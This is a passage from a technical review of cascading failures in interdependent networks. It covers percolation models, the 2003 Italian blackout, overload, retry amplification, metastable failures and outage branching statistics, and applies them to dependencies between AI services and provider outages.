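Interdependence does not always make a collapse more abrupt. In *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) confirmed that interdependent random networks collapse in a sudden jump, then ran the same model on regular grids. They gave both grids the same nodes and deleted links at random from each, so a node's neighbours in either grid were close by. To distinguish a jump from a steep decline, they used a faster algorithm that adds nodes one at a time. They ran it over a million times on the smallest two-dimensional grids and about 10,000 times on the largest, which were 512 nodes wide.

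Just above the threshold p_c, the size of the giant cluster grows in proportion to (p − p_c)^β. A smaller β means a steeper change, and a true jump would have a β of zero. Coupling the grids made the collapse slightly less abrupt. In two dimensions, the measured β was 0.172 for the coupled grids, compared with 0.139 for a single grid. In three dimensions, the values were 0.51 and 0.417.

*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) seems to contradict this. In its simulations, two square grids collapse abruptly at any level of coupling above zero, and full coupling cuts the share of nodes they can lose before collapsing from about 41% to 17%. The results differ because partner nodes in these grids can be far apart, whereas Son, Grassberger and Paczuski gave them the same location. Gross and colleagues describe what happens at intermediate distances. When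 partners are close together, damage in one grid falls next to existing damage in the other, and little else breaks. Beyond a critical distance, a patch of damage can form by chance and spread outwards until both grids have failed. In some conditions, a hole above a certain radius destroys the whole system, and that radius does not depend on the system's size.

*Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) shows that collapse is also gradual when two networks share most of their links, because both then break in the same places. AI services can behave similarly. If an application's model and database run in the same data centre, a power failure there stops the application once. If they run in different data centres, a failure in either stops it, and each failure may also stop other applications far from the first.

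Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could prove the theory on real infrastructure, because researchers cannot control such systems. Their experimental evidence comes from two superconducting networks separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. Each network alone lost superconductivity gradually as it warmed, but when the two were coupled, both changed state abruptly at the same temperature. The experiment confirms that mutual coupling can produce a jump in a physical system, but it provides no evidence on whether power grids or AI services follow the model's rules.

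### The Italian blackout of 2003

Papers on coupled networks often start from the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. In Son, Bizhani and colleagues' account, a failure in the power grid disrupted a computer network that depended on it, and the loss of communication then caused further failures in the grid. Havlin and colleagues include a map of Italy on which the failure of one power station leads to a blackout of more than half the system. The map uses the real positions of stations and servers, but the failures on it come from a model run that assigns each server to its nearest power station, not from a record of the 2003 blackout.

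The official investigation by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes a different sequence in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). A heavily loaded Swiss power line shut down at 03:01 after an electrical discharge to a tree. Its load moved to other lines, one of which was soon running at about 110% of its capacity, which it could do safely for roughly 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordinators telephoned Rome and asked Italy to reduce its imports by 300 megawatts. The reduction took another ten minutes and was too small. At 03:25 the overloaded line also discharged to a tree and shut down, and Italy's remaining connections to the European grid cut out within about 12 seconds.

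Italy was now about 6,600 megawatts short, roughly a quarter of its demand. Voltage and frequency fell, and many generators disconnected themselves. Berizzi (2004) explains in *The Italian 2003 blackout* that the automatic system for cutting off customers could not reduce demand enough to restore the balance. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

None of this required a communication network to fail. UCTE's list of reasons why 62 large thermal units shut down includes low frequency, turbine protection and boiler failure, but not loss of communications. The people involved did communicate badly, but the telephone worked and the failure was one of procedure. The Swiss and Italian operators disagree about whether the telephone call mentioned the failed line. In the *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), the Italian energy regulator (AEEG) and its French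 counterpart blame the Swiss companies for late and inadequate measures.

Communications did break down later, while engineers were restoring power. From 06:31 to 13:17 the national control centre in Rome received no data from around Florence and the area north of Rome, and from 08:50 it also received none from Naples and Palermo. UCTE judged that the first loss had little effect on the restoration time, but reported that faulty remote controls slowed the work, especially in the south, where staff had to go to substations in person. For the grid, communications were mainly a recovery dependency, something a service needs to restart but not to keep running.

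The blackout is therefore only partial evidence for a two-way cascade. Power failures probably disrupted communications, and this made recovery harder, but the record does not show communication failures shutting down power stations during the collapse. Later papers cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) for the two-way cascade, but it simulates effects in only one direction, from the Italian grid to the country's research internet. Communications can also help to contain a cascade. In most of the physics-based simulations in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014), coupling a grid to a communication network reduced the grid's vulnerability.

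The same record gives reason to doubt the largest-cluster rule, even for power grids. During the 2003 collapse, a small area of southern Italy kept its electricity because one power plant could supply it separately. In May 1993, most of the Italian grid separated from the rest of Europe after a similar series of line failures and lost 4,100 megawatts of imports. Automatic cuts brought supply and demand back into balance, and the separated grid kept running. An isolated piece of a grid, whatever its size, can survive if it has enough generation and stable voltage.

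### From giant clusters to particular suppliers

Nobody seems to have tested these models on AI services, but we can check whether their rules make sense there. Valdez and colleagues use one rule between networks, where a node fails when its partner does, and another within each network, where a node fails when it leaves the giant cluster. The partner rule describes a hard dependency, and AI services have many of those. The cluster rule is much harder to defend, because a chatbot depends on its particular model, login service and servers, not on a connection to most of the AI industry.

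The invented network of eight services, in which M and N are the rival models, L is the login service and R is the router, shows how much this matters. The table compares the halts that follow from what each service needs with those that the cluster rule predicts when one service stops:

| Service that stops | Other services that halt | Other services that halt under the cluster rule |
|---|---|---|
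| M | T, U, V | T, V |
| L | S, U | None |
| R | S | N |

When R stops, the cluster rule gets both N and S wrong. N loses its only link and drops out of the cluster, although a model can run without customers. S stays in the cluster through its link to L, although the support desk can't answer anyone without a router. The rule would be more reasonable for equipment that passes messages for its neighbours, such as network links between data centres, because any route to the destination will do.

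Extra links also have different effects in percolation models and dependency graphs. In a percolation model, they protect a node by giving it more routes to the giant cluster, so the thresholds fall as k rises. In a dependency graph, an extra arrow into a service may be another supplier whose loss would halt it. The largest of Khan and Farea's Alibaba graphs has about seven links per service if one ignores direction. Treated as a single random network, it would keep a giant cluster until about 86% of its services had failed. But with only 14% of services still working, a service with three hard dependencies would have about a 0.3% chance that all three worked.

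Most dependencies between AI services run in one direction only, and Son, Bizhani and colleagues state that their equations do not apply to such dependencies. The models also start by removing a large random share of nodes, whereas an outage usually starts with one component. If nearly all agents use one of three model families, the average effect of removing random nodes is a poor estimate of the effect of losing one of those families.

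The self-consistent method behind the equations is still useful with a better rule. Suppose that every service in a very large network has h needs, such as a model and a login service, and s possible suppliers for each need, chosen at random from the whole network. A service works if it has not failed itself and if, for every need, at least one supplier works. After the cascade, the share w of services that still work satisfies:

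w = p(1 − (1 − w)^s)^h

If each service has one need and two possible suppliers, w declines gradually and reaches zero when half of the services fail at the start. If each has two needs, with two possible suppliers for each, w drops abruptly from two thirds to zero when about 16% of the services fail at the start. A third supplier for each need raises this threshold to about 35%.

The abrupt collapse can therefore happen even without the largest-cluster rule if services have several needs at once, because a small group of survivors is unlikely to meet all of them. But it does require loops of dependence, like those in this invented network, through which a loss can return to the services that passed it on. If suppliers never depended on their users, halts would pass down through the layers once and stop at the bottom, and the final damage would rise smoothly with the initial damage. AI services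 are mostly layered but have some loops. Khan and Farea's simulations, in which faults returned to their source, suggest that ordinary software has loops too. An operator who wants to know whether a sudden collapse is possible should therefore look first for loops, and then for services in those loops with several needs and few substitutes.

Spare suppliers also still help under the new rule, but the formula probably exaggerates how much. It assumes that suppliers fail independently, which is wrong for two that share a cloud region. It also assumes that a supplier still running can serve everyone who switches to it, however much extra work they bring.

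## Adding overload, retries and switching between providers

A service can halt while all its suppliers are working if requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Suppose a model can answer ten requests a second and eleven arrive. The queue grows by one request every second, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes a minute to reach the front. If users give up after 30 seconds, by then the model is working at full speed on answers that nobody will read. The dependency graph has not changed, since every arrow still starts at a working supplier.

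AI providers sometimes run out of capacity. On 10 February 2026, demand from paying ChatGPT users exceeded what one group of GPT-5.2 servers could handle, and OpenAI reported about 105 minutes of elevated errors. The group had not fully recovered from an earlier reallocation of servers, so it had less spare capacity than engineers expected. On 4 March, a scheduling system at OpenAI carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which cut the capacity behind several models for about half an hour. On 30 July, OpenAI had too little capacity for the processing that some conversations needed. Request counts can therefore be a poor measure of load, because one long conversation may need as much computing as many short ones.

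### Capacity as a multiple of normal load

A simple rule for adding capacity to a network model comes from Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. They gave each node a capacity C in proportion to the load L that it normally carries:

C = (1 + α)L

The tolerance α is the node's spare capacity as a share of its normal load, so a node with α = 0.2 can carry 20% more than usual. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. A cascade then runs as follows:

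1. One node fails.
2. The traffic that used to pass through it takes new shortest paths, which changes the load on other nodes.
3. Every node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails.
4. The traffic moves again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs. At α = 0.2, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry double its normal load, the largest connected group shrank by more than 20%. Removing a node at random usually did little damage, because most nodes carry little traffic. Networks in which every node had exactly three links did not cascade even at α = 0.05.

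In their results for the power grid of the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even at α = 1. Removing the nodes with the most links set off no such cascade, so ranking nodes by their number of links would have missed the dangerous ones. In randomly connected networks, by contrast, *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) found that a node's load depends mainly on its number of links. Real grids have structure that weakens this relationship.

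The overload model only partly suits AI services. A request to an AI service ends at the AI model rather than passing through it to somewhere else, and if that model halts, the request goes to whichever substitute someone has configured. Somebody therefore has to measure the loads, because they cannot be calculated from the network's layout. The capacity rule is still useful. To absorb an extra load D, a service needs α to be at least D/L.

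### A fallback that widens the cascade

In the invented network of eight services, T and U need model M, V needs T, and the support desk S needs the router R, which can use either M or M's rival, N. Suppose N normally carries 40 units of load from customers outside the map and has capacity for 70, so its α is 0.75. R normally sends 40 units to M.

When M halts, R diverts its 40 units to N, whose load rises to 80. N would need an α of at least 1 to cope. Under Motter and Lai's rule it halts, which leaves R without a model and S without a router. The analyst now has a third count to set beside the two from the map:

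| What the analyst includes | Other services that halt after M | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrow, but no fallback | T, U, V, R, S | 5 |
| R's fallback | T, U, V | 3 |
| R's fallback and N's capacity | T, U, V, N, R, S | 6 |

In the third count, only the login service L keeps running. R, S and N all halt, along with any of N's outside customers who have no other model. The fallback has widened the cascade, because if R had been unable to switch, R and S would still have halted but N would have kept running.

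If R sends only 30 units to N, the total is 70 and N survives. S then runs at 75% of its normal volume, and the reach is back to three. One setting in R determines whether three or six services halt, and a dependency graph would not normally record that setting.

Spare capacity is also easy to count twice. If a second router uses N as its fallback, each operator may check that N has 30 units to spare and limit its own traffic to that amount. Both checks are correct, but N still halts when both routers switch at once. The providers' relative size also matters, because if one carries five times a rival's load and a tenth of that moves to the rival, the rival's load rises by half.

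### How much connection helps

Connections that let load move between networks can also protect them. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a sandpile model, in which grains of sand represent load. The simulation drops grains on nodes at random, and nodes with more links can hold more grains. A node with too many grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A small share of grains disappears along the way, so the network doesn't fill up.

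Their main simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes, with three links per node inside each network. Each node also had a probability p of a link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. At higher values of p, the chance rose again.

Some connection helps because the other network usually absorbs the load that reaches it, and very little load has to move. In this model each toppling causes one more on average, and at p = 0.075 fewer than 2% of the new topplings are in the other network. With more connections, cascades from the other network arrive more often, and load that has moved away comes back more easily. Each new link also adds capacity, which in a sandpile soon fills with more sand, so the largest cascades across both networks combined grew as p rose. When Brummitt and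 colleagues moved existing links instead of adding new ones, these largest cascades did not grow significantly.

The best amount of connection also differs between connected networks. When one network had three links per node and the other four, the weaker network had the fewest large cascades at p ≈ 0.05 and the stronger one at p ≈ 0.3. Similarly, a small AI provider could be better off if only a few of a large rival's customers named it as their fallback, while the rival's customers would prefer to have that option.

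Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on two real power grids in the south-eastern United States. The largest cascades in one grid became smaller as the number of connections between the grids rose from none to eight and then sixteen. However, the figure of 0.075 can't be used directly for AI services, because a new link in the sandpile adds capacity, whereas N gains no servers when R names it as a fallback. The protective effect should carry over only while the load that switches is small compared with the spare capacity available to take it.

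### How retries multiply

A retry repeats a request that failed or took too long. Retries hide brief faults well, but during an overload they add work just when the supplier already has too much. The attempts multiply if several layers retry independently. Suppose an agent, an application, a gateway and a model's front end each make up to three attempts to reach the layer below, and the database at the bottom is failing. One request from a user can then produce this many requests to the database:

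3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives 243 as the equivalent figure for five layers. Google gives 64 for three layers that make four attempts each. Analysts should check whether a setting counts attempts or retries, because three retries after a first attempt make four attempts, and four layers with that setting can produce 256 requests.

The figure of 81 is a ceiling, which a request reaches only if nearly everything fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability f, the four layers together amount to a single series of up to 81 attempts, and the average number is:

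(1 − f^81) / (1 − f)

This gives 2 attempts when half of them fail, 10 when 90% fail, and about 56 when 99% fail. Layered retries therefore add little load during a small fault but multiply it many times during a severe one.

In an overload, the failure rate depends on the load. Suppose N receives 80 new requests a second, can answer 70, and rejects the rest without doing any work. If users make up to three attempts per request, N's total load settles at 140 requests a second, of which half fail. With up to 81 attempts, it settles at about 2,760. N still answers 70 a second in both cases, but only because we assumed that rejecting requests takes no work. Real servers do some work to reject each request, and they waste much more on requests that they answer after the user has given up.

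Suppose N's queue has become so long that every answer arrives too late, and every user makes all three attempts. M then recovers, and R takes its 40 units back. N's own customers still generate 40 new requests a second, which become 120 with retries, so N remains overloaded even though the original cause has gone. The overload can end only if new requests fall below 70/3, or about 23 a second, little more than half of N's normal demand.

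### Overload that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a spike in demand or a loss of capacity pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop sustains the overload after the trigger has gone. AWS described a similar state, congestive collapse, in its account of the October 2025 outage.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) summarises a 2022 survey of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. The outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors triggered about 45% and load spikes about 35%. The survey drew on published outages, so it probably under-represents short ones.

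An outage at OpenAI on 20 April 2026 had most of these features. According to OpenAI, a temporary disruption exposed a lack of spare capacity in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. Retries, caching and routing then amplified the overload and kept the service from recovering smoothly. Extra logins were probably part of this feedback loop, because ChatGPT prompted some users to log in again and OpenAI plans to stop backend errors from triggering unnecessary logins. Engineers reduced traffic, moved some of it to healthier servers and stored authentication results for longer. Full recovery took about 100 minutes. OpenAI does not say when the original disruption ended, so its account fits a metastable failure but does not prove one.

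The outage of 14 July 2026, by contrast, was ordinary overload, which ended when its cause was removed. A routing change sent too much ChatGPT traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and errors continued for about 40 minutes. OpenAI saw service recover within about a minute after engineers reversed the change. It is therefore useful to check outage reports for how long recovery took once the trigger was removed.

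### When a system gets stuck

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, worked out when a system can enter such a state. Their basic example is one server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Users wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In a simulation, demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

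The model tracks only the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be retried. For each combination, it gives the rates at which both numbers rise and fall. Both tend to shrink when the queue is short, but when it is long, so many requests time out that retries refill the queue as fast as the server empties it. Without retries, the queue tends to empty if requests arrive more slowly than the server can process them and to stay full if they arrive faster, whatever its current length.

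Alvaro and colleagues then varied one setting at a time and kept the others at their original values. The system could get stuck under these conditions:

| Setting | Original value | Range in which the system can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving per second | 9.5 | 9 to 10.5 |
| Requests handled per second | 10 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| Time before users give up | 9 seconds | 5 to 10 seconds |
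| Longest possible queue | 100 requests | Over 90 requests |

A longer queue makes the trap possible here, even though it might look like extra protection. When the service processes ten requests a second, anyone behind 90 others waits nine seconds, which is when users give up.

R's limit of 30 units also seems too high given these ranges, because it leaves N running at exactly 100% of capacity. If N behaved like the server in the example, its load would have to stay below 90% of capacity, or 63 units. R could then send only 23 units, and S would run at about 58%.

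Low utilisation does not guarantee safety either. In another example, based on an industrial service, a server with 32 workers receives one request every two seconds and passes it to a second server that can handle 2.8 requests per second. The second server normally uses less than a fifth of its capacity. But if a surge occupies all 32 workers, the second server has over 11 seconds of work waiting, and requests time out after five seconds. Alvaro and colleagues' indicator of recovery time for this system was 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, although engineers would step in long before then.

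In the basic example, reducing arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second was enough for a quick recovery. This is a much smaller cut than N needed in the calculation above, probably because the server's queue holds only about ten seconds of work, so some answers still arrive in time. Alvaro and colleagues also proved that their model always recovers eventually without intervention. These results come from simulations and from a model that had to be adjusted to match the simulations, so the exact ranges apply only to the example. An operator would have to fit the model again for each service.

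*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metastable failures from their underlying cause, a metastable fault, which is a weakness in a system's design that may produce them. The fault is a loop in which each component's attempt to recover pushes the next component further from normal. In a retry storm, users waiting for answers retry their requests, which overloads the server. The server works through its queue in order, so it wastes effort on repeats of requests it has already answered while new users wait, and they retry too.

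Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires such a loop. But a loop does not always lead to failure. In their example, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, and users retry every four steps. A small surge in demand caused only a brief disturbance, while a larger one left a backlog that kept growing. The outcome depends on the order in which the system does its work.

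Halts spread from supplier to user, while retries add load in the opposite direction. Any user that retries can therefore form a loop with its supplier, even if the dependency graph has no loops. An analyst needs to record retry behaviour for each arrow in the graph to find these loops.

Exponential backoff, in which users wait longer after each failed attempt, gives the server time to clear its queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer that the server answer first attempts before retries, because this ends the loop without making users wait longer between attempts. They argue that rejecting traffic, the standard response, treats a symptom. This seems right for prevention, but during an outage, reducing the load may be the operator's quickest option.

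Looking only for overload can also miss some cases. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which a fault of the same kind kept the number of active servers oscillating.

### Load moving between AI providers

Shifts of load within one provider are well documented. In one incident at OpenAI, a cloud company took one copy of a database offline for scheduled maintenance. That copy's traffic moved to the remaining copies, which slowed under the extra load. Unexpected retries from other internal services added to the load.

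Evidence of load shifting between providers is much thinner. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that searches for Claude nearly doubled during a ChatGPT outage and that DeepSeek's traffic rose by 109%. Searches and visits don't measure computing load, and the article attributes the search figures only to "market intelligence". If DeepSeek's load had risen by the same percentage as its traffic, it would have needed an α of at least 1.09 to keep up.

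Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes a Claude outage that coincided with an influx of users who had left ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to deploy models in US defence networks. Tom's Guide writes that the influx "may help explain" the errors. This suggests that demand can move quickly enough to strain a rival, though these users left in protest, not because ChatGPT was down. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT during the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026.

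Reports from users are consistent with tight capacity at Anthropic. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the website Downdetector received 314,996 reports of problems with Claude in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly three times as many in March as in February. The reports clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models. However, growth in the number of users also increases the number of reports.

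The small number of applications that can switch providers has probably limited switching so far. A person can open another chatbot in seconds, but eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that an application tied to one provider needs its developers to set up switching logic beforehand. As more developers do this, load shifts should become larger and more sudden, because thousands of routers can switch within the same minute. Measuring these shifts would require the receiving provider's minute-by-minute load, in units of computing, broken down by customer. The providers presumably have these figures.

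### Comparing the remedies

Operators have several ways to keep an overload from spreading. They have quite different effects on the network of eight services when M halts and R diverts 40 units to N:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | With at least 10 more units, N can carry the full 80 and S runs normally | N's breaking point, its peak load, and the load that all fallback users together would send |
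| Retry limit | N receives fewer repeats, but is still 10 units over capacity | Attempts per original request at each layer |
| Circuit breaker | R stops calling N when errors pass a limit, so N survives but S halts | Normal error rate, and how long N takes to recover |
| Load shedding | N rejects 10 units, and if it does so evenly, all its users get 87.5% of their requests answered | The cost of rejecting a request compared with answering it |
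| Priority queue | N serves its existing customers first, and S runs at 75% | How much load is in each class, and whether the top class fits within capacity |

Spare capacity is the only one of these that serves everybody, but idle AI hardware is expensive. Google's rule of thumb is to have enough clusters for peak load plus two more. If peak load is 19,000 requests a second and each cluster can handle 5,000, that means six clusters instead of four. Google warns that even good capacity planning may not prevent a cascade after the loss of a major part of the infrastructure.

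Retry limits prevent retries from amplifying an overload, but they can't help if first attempts alone exceed capacity. AWS recommends retrying at only one layer and adding a random delay so that users don't all retry at the same moment. Its client software also gives each user a stock of retry tokens and slows retries to a fixed rate once the stock runs out. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota among the default settings.

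AWS warns that circuit breakers create a separate mode of operation that is hard to test and can significantly lengthen recovery. A breaker between R and N protects N, but one between R and M makes R stop calling M sooner and send the whole load to N at once.

Load shedding featured in more than 55% of the recoveries in the survey that Borrill summarises. It works well only if a server can reject requests early and with little computation. It also depends on its own software, which can fail. OpenAI reported that its coding tool Codex rejected valid requests on 2 June 2026 because a system that supports the tool's rate limits had become unhealthy. A dependency graph should therefore include protective systems.

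A priority queue that puts first attempts ahead of retries works only if the server can tell them apart. This is easy within one company, but when R calls another company's model, R has to label its retries. N's provider would also have to decide whether long-standing customers come before those who arrive during another provider's outage.

All of these remedies interact with timeouts, the limits on how long a user waits. AWS chooses an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout to the response time that 99.9% of requests normally beat. A timeout that is too short causes needless retries, but a very long one can be just as harmful. In an example from Google, a service has 1,000 workers and only 5% of its requests hang. With a 100-second timeout, the hanging requests occupy so many workers that about 80% of all requests fail. Timeouts are probably harder to choose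 for AI models than for most software, because a normal answer can take from a second to many minutes.

Google's most important advice is to test a service until it breaks and then reduce the load to see when it recovers. The load at which it recovers can be far below the load at which it breaks. In Google's example, a service works at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy by then, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can stabilise. An analyst needs to know both loads for N to predict what M's halt would do to it, and the dependency graph shows neither.

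## Estimating spread from past outages: lessons from power grids

An analyst can also estimate how far halts spread by counting what followed earlier ones, without modelling loads or capacities. Power grids are a good place to test this approach. North American utilities routinely record the minute each transmission line goes out of service, and a public set of these records covers 14 years. Engineers can also calculate the flow on every line if they know which lines are working and where power enters and leaves the grid. Researchers can therefore check predictions from a grid's layout against calculated flows, and check both against the recorded outages.

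### How well a grid's layout predicts blackouts

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared layout scores with simulated blackouts on a standard 300-node test grid and 40 regional grids from the eastern United States, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each. They removed up to ten nodes from each grid, one at a time, either at random or starting with those that had the most links, carried the most power, carried the least power, or lay on the most shortest paths between other nodes.

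They measured the damage in three ways:

- Characteristic path length is the average distance between pairs of nodes, counted in links.
- Connectivity loss is one minus the average share of the grid's generators that a node can still reach. If half the nodes can reach all ten generators and the other half can reach only six, the loss is 1 − (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.2.
- Blackout size is the amount of demand that loses power in a simulation. After each failure the simulation recalculates the flows, removes overloaded lines and repeats until no line is overloaded.

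On average, the three measures gave similar results, and most targeted attacks did more damage than random failures. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least.

In individual simulations, however, the grid's layout predicted blackout size poorly. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so a straight-line prediction from connectivity loss would explain only about 23% of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, which most resemble accidents, the correlation was 0.210. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% led to very large blackouts. The most dangerous type of attack also depended on the measure used. It was the attack on nodes that lie on many shortest paths when measured by path length, on nodes with the most links when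 measured by connectivity loss, and on nodes carrying the most power when measured by blackout size.

*Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) points out that this comparison covered only two layout measures and used a simplified flow model. The paper sorts models into four classes: those that treat all nodes alike, distinguish generators from customers, add capacities, or calculate physical flows. A dependency graph of AI services that labels hard dependencies and fallbacks belongs roughly in the second class, and adding each AI model's spare capacity moves it into the third. The low correlation is therefore a reason for caution about simple maps, and richer ones may do better.

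### Counting generations of outages

A branching process is a model in which each outage causes a random number of further outages, which can cause more in turn. The propagation rate λ is the average number that each outage directly causes. To estimate it, the analyst divides each incident into generations: the halts that started it, those that followed directly, those that followed these, and so on. Here are four invented incidents among AI services:

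| Incident | Halts in each generation | Starting halts | Caused halts | All halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each of the eight halts could have caused others, and together they caused four. So:

λ = 4/8 = 0.5

On average, one starting halt causes λ others, which cause λ² more, and so on. The average total, including the starting halt, is:

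1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ) = 2

This matches the record of eight halts from four starts. The formula holds only if λ is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade could grow until no services were left to halt. An estimate made this way is always below 1, because every recorded incident includes at least one halt that no other halt caused. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule out much worse behavior at times.

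The average also hides a wide range of outcomes. If the number of halts that each halt causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption, the chance that one starting halt leads to exactly n halts in total is:

(λn)^(n − 1) × exp(−λn) / n!

With λ = 0.5, about 61% of starting halts cause nothing further, but about 13% lead to a total of four or more.

In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015) grouped 14 years of one utility's outage records into cascades and generations. They counted only automatic outages, not planned ones. A gap of an hour or more between outages started a new cascade, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation, because automatic protection acts within a minute. The 10,942 outages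 formed 6,687 cascades, of which 84% ended after one generation. Later generations contained 3,031 of the outages, so λ was about 0.28 and each starting outage led to about 1.4 outages in total, including itself.

If a storm brings down two lines ten minutes apart, the outages look like a cascade, and counting them as one inflates λ. Dobson and colleagues did test how much of their result could be coincidence by giving the same outages random times, which lowered λ to 0.08. They also estimated that, excluding the first outage in each cascade, about 6% of the outages were independent of the others.

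The estimate of λ also depends on the choice of gap. Shortening the gap from an hour to 30 minutes raised the number of cascades to 7,332. Each of the 645 extra cascades starts with at least one outage that was previously counted as caused by another, so λ would have been at most 0.22.

A single λ also understates the danger of long cascades. The table compares the utility's records with what a constant rate would produce:

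| Generation | Outages recorded | Ratio to the previous generation | Outages if λ were always 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7,911 | – | 7,911 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.17 | 2,191 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.37 | 607 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.55 | 168 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Starting outages rarely cause others because utilities run their grids to withstand the loss of any one component. Once several lines are out, the grid has less margin. A better model uses one rate for the first step, here 0.17, and another for all later steps, about 0.56 in these records. The average total is still 1.4, but large cascades are much more likely than under a constant rate.

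### Where the next outage happens

Dobson and colleagues also used the outage records to draw a map of 361 substations and 614 lines, and measured how far each generation of outages was from the one before. In 23% of cases the same line went out again, and in 17% the next outage was on a neighbouring line. The other 60% were farther away. Half of the steps between generations covered more than 100 miles, and an eighth covered more than 400.

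When a line fails, the power it was carrying moves to all the parallel routes at once and can overload a line far away. Two lines can therefore influence each other strongly without sharing a substation. An influence graph records these relationships directly. Its nodes are the lines, and an arrow from one line to another shows how often the second went out in the generation after the first.

In *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015) built such a graph from simulations of the Polish grid, which has 2,896 lines and transformers. They simulated the loss of every possible pair of these components, almost 4.2 million cases, of which 3,170 caused at least one further outage. Most components caused no further outages, while a few caused many. The graph looked very different from the physical grid, which they argue at least partly explains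 why scores based on a grid's layout disagree with simulated blackouts.

The graph also shows which components start large cascades and which keep them going. In a small test grid with nine lines, one line caused 3.78 further outages on average, while none of the others caused more than one. But this line never went out because of another outage, so making it more resistant to other lines' failures would not have made any cascade smaller, although preventing its initial failure would have helped a lot.

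Hines, Dobson and Rezaei used an influence graph to choose the ten lines in the Polish grid that seemed most important for keeping cascades going, then doubled those lines' limits and reran the simulations. The propagation rate after the first generation fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the probability of a cascade with 50 or more outages fell by 94%. A standard method ranks lines by how much their loss strains the rest of the grid. In 614 severe cases, upgrades chosen this way reduced the average number of further outages from 55.8 to 42.5, while those chosen with the influence graph reduced it to 14.1.

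Zhou, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data*, built a later version from real records. They explain the method with four invented cascades, in which line 1 goes out alone three times. Line 3 goes out next one of those times, and nothing follows the other two, so the arrow from line 1 to line 3 has a probability of one third. When two lines go out together, the pair gets its own node, because it is hard to tell which of them caused the next outage.

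Zhou and colleagues applied this to the same utility's records and defined a large cascade as one with at least ten generations. They identified the ten lines most involved in the later stages of large cascades. The model predicts that upgrading these lines so that other outages are 80% less likely to bring them down would reduce the probability of a large cascade by 45%, compared with an average of 11% for ten random lines. Upgrading the ten lines that most often start cascades would reduce the number of cascades of all sizes by 19%. The two groups of ten had no lines in common.

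Nobody has upgraded the lines to test these predictions, which are based on few large cascades. In the model, 0.22% of cascades are large, or about 15 in 14 years. An arrow shows only that one outage tends to follow another. If storms often cross both lines, the arrow between them may be strong even if neither affects the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish such causes. The method can combine recorded steps into new sequences, but it leaves out any step from one outage to the next that is missing from the records.

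### When coupling reduces the risk

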